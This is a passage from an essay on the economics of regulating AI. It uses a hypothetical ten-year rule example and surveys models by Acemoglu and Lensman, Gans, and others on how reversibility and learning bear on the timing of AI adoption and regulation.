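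In one version of Pindyck's model, a government can permanently end a kind of pollution at an unrecoverable cost, while the harm per unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a threshold of harm at which the government should act. Pindyck multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes less predictable. If the harm typically changes by 20 per cent a year with no expected trend, and the discount rate is 4 per cent, γ is 2. The government should then wait until the harm reaches twice the ordinary threshold.

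Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts political inflexibility among the costs that make a policy hard to reverse, and reports that these costs often outweigh the irreversibility of environmental damage. He re-examines that result for damage that becomes permanent past a tipping point. Publishing a dangerous AI model's weights is closer to crossing a tipping point than to gradual pollution, so the usual result may not apply.

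### A new rule over ten years

In this example, a new rule has a 50 per cent chance of being necessary. It brings a gain of 10 a year for ten years if it is necessary and costs 8 a year if it isn't. The units could be hundreds of millions of dollars, and the example ignores interest. The expected value is the average of the results in the two cases.

| Choice | If the rule is necessary | If it is unnecessary | Expected value |
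|---|---|---|---|
| Never enact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enact for good | +100 | −80 | +10 |
| Wait two years for an evaluation that is always right | +80 | 0 | +40 |
| Wait two years for one that is right 60% of the time | +48 | −25.6 | +11.2 |
| Wait two years for one that is right 55% of the time | +44 | −28.8 | +7.6 |
| Wait two years, then enact whatever the evaluators find | +80 | −64 | +8 |
| Enact now, and repeal after two years if unnecessary | +100 | −16 | +42 |
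| The same, but repeal succeeds only half the time | +100 | −48 | +26 |

If legislators had to decide today and could never reverse the decision, they should enact the rule, because its expected value is +10 and doing nothing is worth 0. But waiting for a perfect evaluation has an expected value of +40. If the rule is necessary, waiting loses two years of gains, or 20. If it is unnecessary, waiting avoids a loss of 80. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting is worth 30 more on average than enacting the rule now, and this difference is the quasi-option value.

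That advantage shrinks quickly when the evaluators make mistakes. Suppose they are right 60 per cent of the time and legislators follow their advice. If the rule is necessary, it will pass 60 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.6 × 80, or 48. If it is unnecessary, it will still pass 40 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.4 × 64, or 25.6. When the two cases are equally likely, the expected value of waiting is +11.2, barely better than enacting the rule at once. The evaluators have to be right about 58 per cent of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.

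If the evaluators are right 55 per cent of the time, following their findings is worse than enacting the rule after two years regardless. Even when they call the rule unnecessary, there is a 45 per cent chance that they are wrong, so enacting it has an expected value of 0.45 × 80 − 0.55 × 64, or +0.8, and legislators should pass it anyway. The evaluation cannot change their decision, so they have waited two years for nothing. The European Commission's reports on message scanning, which twice called the data insufficient, were even less useful than this to anyone deciding whether scanning was proportionate.

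The result also depends on how sure legislators are at the start that the rule is necessary. If they put the probability above 80 per cent, they should enact it permanently and at once, even if a perfect evaluation is only two years away. At exactly 80 per cent, both choices are worth +64.

Enacting the rule now is the best choice in the table if legislators are certain to repeal it when a perfect evaluation finds it unnecessary. The loss from an unnecessary rule is then 16 instead of 80, so the expected value is 50 − 8, or +42. If repeal succeeds only half the time, the average loss from an unnecessary rule is 48, and the expected value falls to +26. Repeal has to succeed about 94 per cent of the time for this choice to match waiting for a perfect answer. California took 38 years to replace its furniture standard, so legislators should not assume such good odds.

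An expiry date after two years guarantees that an unnecessary rule will end, but legislators may fail to renew a necessary one. If renewal succeeds half the time, a necessary rule gains 60 on average, and the expected value is 30 − 8, or +22. That is slightly worse than a permanent rule with an even chance of repeal, because in this example losing a necessary rule does more harm each year than keeping an unnecessary one.

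The timing of the harm matters as much as its size. Suppose 80 of the 100 units of benefit fall in the first two years, as they might if the rule prevented the release of a dangerous model that nobody could recall. Legislators who wait for a perfect answer can then gain only the remaining 20 units, and only half the time, so waiting is worth +10. That is no better than enacting the rule permanently without evaluation, and worse than enacting it with even a 50% chance of repeal, which is worth +26. If only 4 of the 100 units fell in the first two years, waiting would be worth +48, more than any other choice.

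### How quickly should AI spread?

Waiting to regulate means holding back a rule while AI spreads. Economists who study AI regulation mostly ask how fast AI itself should spread, so waiting in their models means holding back AI, which usually requires a rule. The argument that Arrow, Fisher and Henry made for keeping choices open can therefore support early regulation as well as delay. The models differ mainly in whether people learn about AI's dangers simply by waiting or only by using it.

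In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model AI as a technology that makes production grow faster in every industry that adopts it but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. They assume that people learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few industries use AI. In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability is still about 8 per cent. The best course in the model is for AI to spread slowly, taking about 40 years to reach every industry if it raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year.

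If AI raises growth to 3.8 per cent, the best pace of adoption is even slower, taking almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. This result holds only if the damage in an industry exceeds what AI produces there. Otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt AI sooner.

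Firms will adopt AI too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing AI use in each industry according to the expected harm that its firms ignore. Where that is impractical, they would ban AI in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough, and leave other industries free to use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it restricts whole industries instead of admitting selected firms to a test. Their case for these early limits assumes that people will learn how dangerous AI is as time passes, even if no one uses it, and that some adoption is irreversible.

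Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the first of these assumptions and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumes that harm comes to light only when people use AI. Suppose an AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has an even chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does damage of 25 in each period. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 10 − 12.5, or −2.5, in the first period. But the release shows whether the AI is dangerous, so the government can withdraw it before the second period if it is. If it is safe, it brings another 10, which adds 5 to the expected value. Release is therefore worth 2.5 overall, compared with 0 for a ban.

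If the government could not withdraw the AI, it would expect to lose 2.5 in each period, so the same release would be worth −5. The case for faster adoption is therefore strongest when adoption can be reversed. When it can't, Gans finds that the chance to learn should make a government that is optimistic about AI more cautious. A pessimistic government, which would otherwise allow no AI, may do better by allowing some use to learn from it.

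Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn from use, but the government in their model can limit the number of users. It either lets a developer release a system to everyone or requires a test on a limited group, and then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Even a small test can be informative. If a million users would reveal the risks for certain, then with one plausible setting 10,000 users would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing them, and 250,000 a 50 per cent chance. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing such a test itself.

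Guerreiro and colleagues prefer testing and approval to taxes because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. A developer that thinks harm is very unlikely won't worry much about paying for it later. If the regulator based a tax on the developer's own forecast, the developer could pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The testing stage also assumes that the government can reverse a release. If it can't, the government in their model allows only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

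Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting with learning by scaling up a technology. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only the second and recommended a fixed tax up to a hard limit. With both ways of learning, they recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much a developer may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and holds it down after bad news.

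The case for this speed limit assumes that developers can never scale the technology back, that they are more willing to take risks than society is, and that the regulator wants the best result in the worst case because it doesn't know what developers know. A developer that chooses to go slower than the cap probably has bad news or wants to keep its options open. Society benefits from that caution too, so the regulator doesn't need to tax developers below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies that do best in the worst case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. They don't say how high the cap should be or who should set it.

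Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. AISI's tests on simulated networks took only days, so experts can learn about hacking ability partly in a laboratory, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Laboratory tests are much less likely to show how a companion chatbot affects teenagers over several years. Gans makes a similar point about schools, where tests may identify the direct effects of AI but miss how students and teachers adapt to it. Limited release is more useful for such harms, if someone measures the results.

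A government may also want to slow AI for reasons other than learning. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy with a limited capacity to adjust to displacement caused by AI. In this model, slower adoption can be better than instant adoption, but only if the gains from the technology are below a certain level.

None of these models includes an evaluator who has to find out what an earlier law achieved, so they support sequencing only indirectly. Their governments also know the probabilities and can enforce whatever they decide, which makes a finely adjusted tax or speed limit look easier than it would be in practice.

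### What the ten-year example leaves out

The ten-year example assumes that legislators who wait can still pass the rule two years later. If they have only a 60 per cent chance of passing it then, waiting for a perfect answer is worth 0.6 × 40, or +24, which is less than enacting it now with an even chance of repeal. If the chance is below 25 per cent, waiting is worth less than enacting the rule permanently. Sometimes the opportunity returns quickly, as it did in California, where Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025 and signed one the following year. But Congress has banned passenger-safety rules for private spaceflight since 2004, even after RAND recommended letting the ban expire.

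The example also assumes the evaluation is equally accurate whether or not the new rule is in force. If so, and if repeal is certain, enacting first is always worth 2 more than waiting, because it adds an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 8 in the first two years. But a new rule that applies everywhere makes the existing rule's effect harder to measure. If it lowers the evaluators' accuracy from 100 to 95 per cent, the value of enacting first falls from +42 to +38.4, below the +40 from waiting. Legislators could avoid most of this drop by starting the new rule in only some regions.

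Rules can also change each other's value. Gans finds that when people learn about AI by using it and can reverse its adoption, policies that limit the damage from AI reduce the benefit of adopting it early to learn about that damage. Similarly, if the existing chatbot law already prevents the worst harm, legislators have less to gain from finding out whether they need a stricter one. If the new rule works only alongside the existing one, they can't judge the new rule without deciding whether to keep both.

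The gains of 10 and costs of 8 also put children's safety and companies' expenses on one scale. Legislators who valued the children's protection at 30 a year instead of 10 would expect +126 from enacting now with an even chance of repeal, and +120 from waiting for a perfect answer, so they would act on the same evidence that led others to wait. The totals also don't show who bears the gains and losses. Children harmed during the two-year wait gain nothing from the better law that follows, while firms may recover much of what an unnecessary rule cost them by charging higher prices.

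People may disagree about the probabilities too. A trade association that puts the chance that the rule is necessary at 30 per cent would expect −26 from enacting it for good and +24 from waiting for a perfect answer. A parents' group that puts the chance at 90 per cent would expect +82 from enacting it and +72 from waiting. Both calculations are correct. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem by judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. This simplifies the model, but the two groups would dispute the use of those beliefs in a hearing.

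An evaluation might bring people's probability estimates closer together, but it can't settle how much companies should have to spend on compliance to keep a child safe. In environmental policy, such value judgments can matter more than the value of waiting. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which the value of keeping the choice open justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than choices such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.
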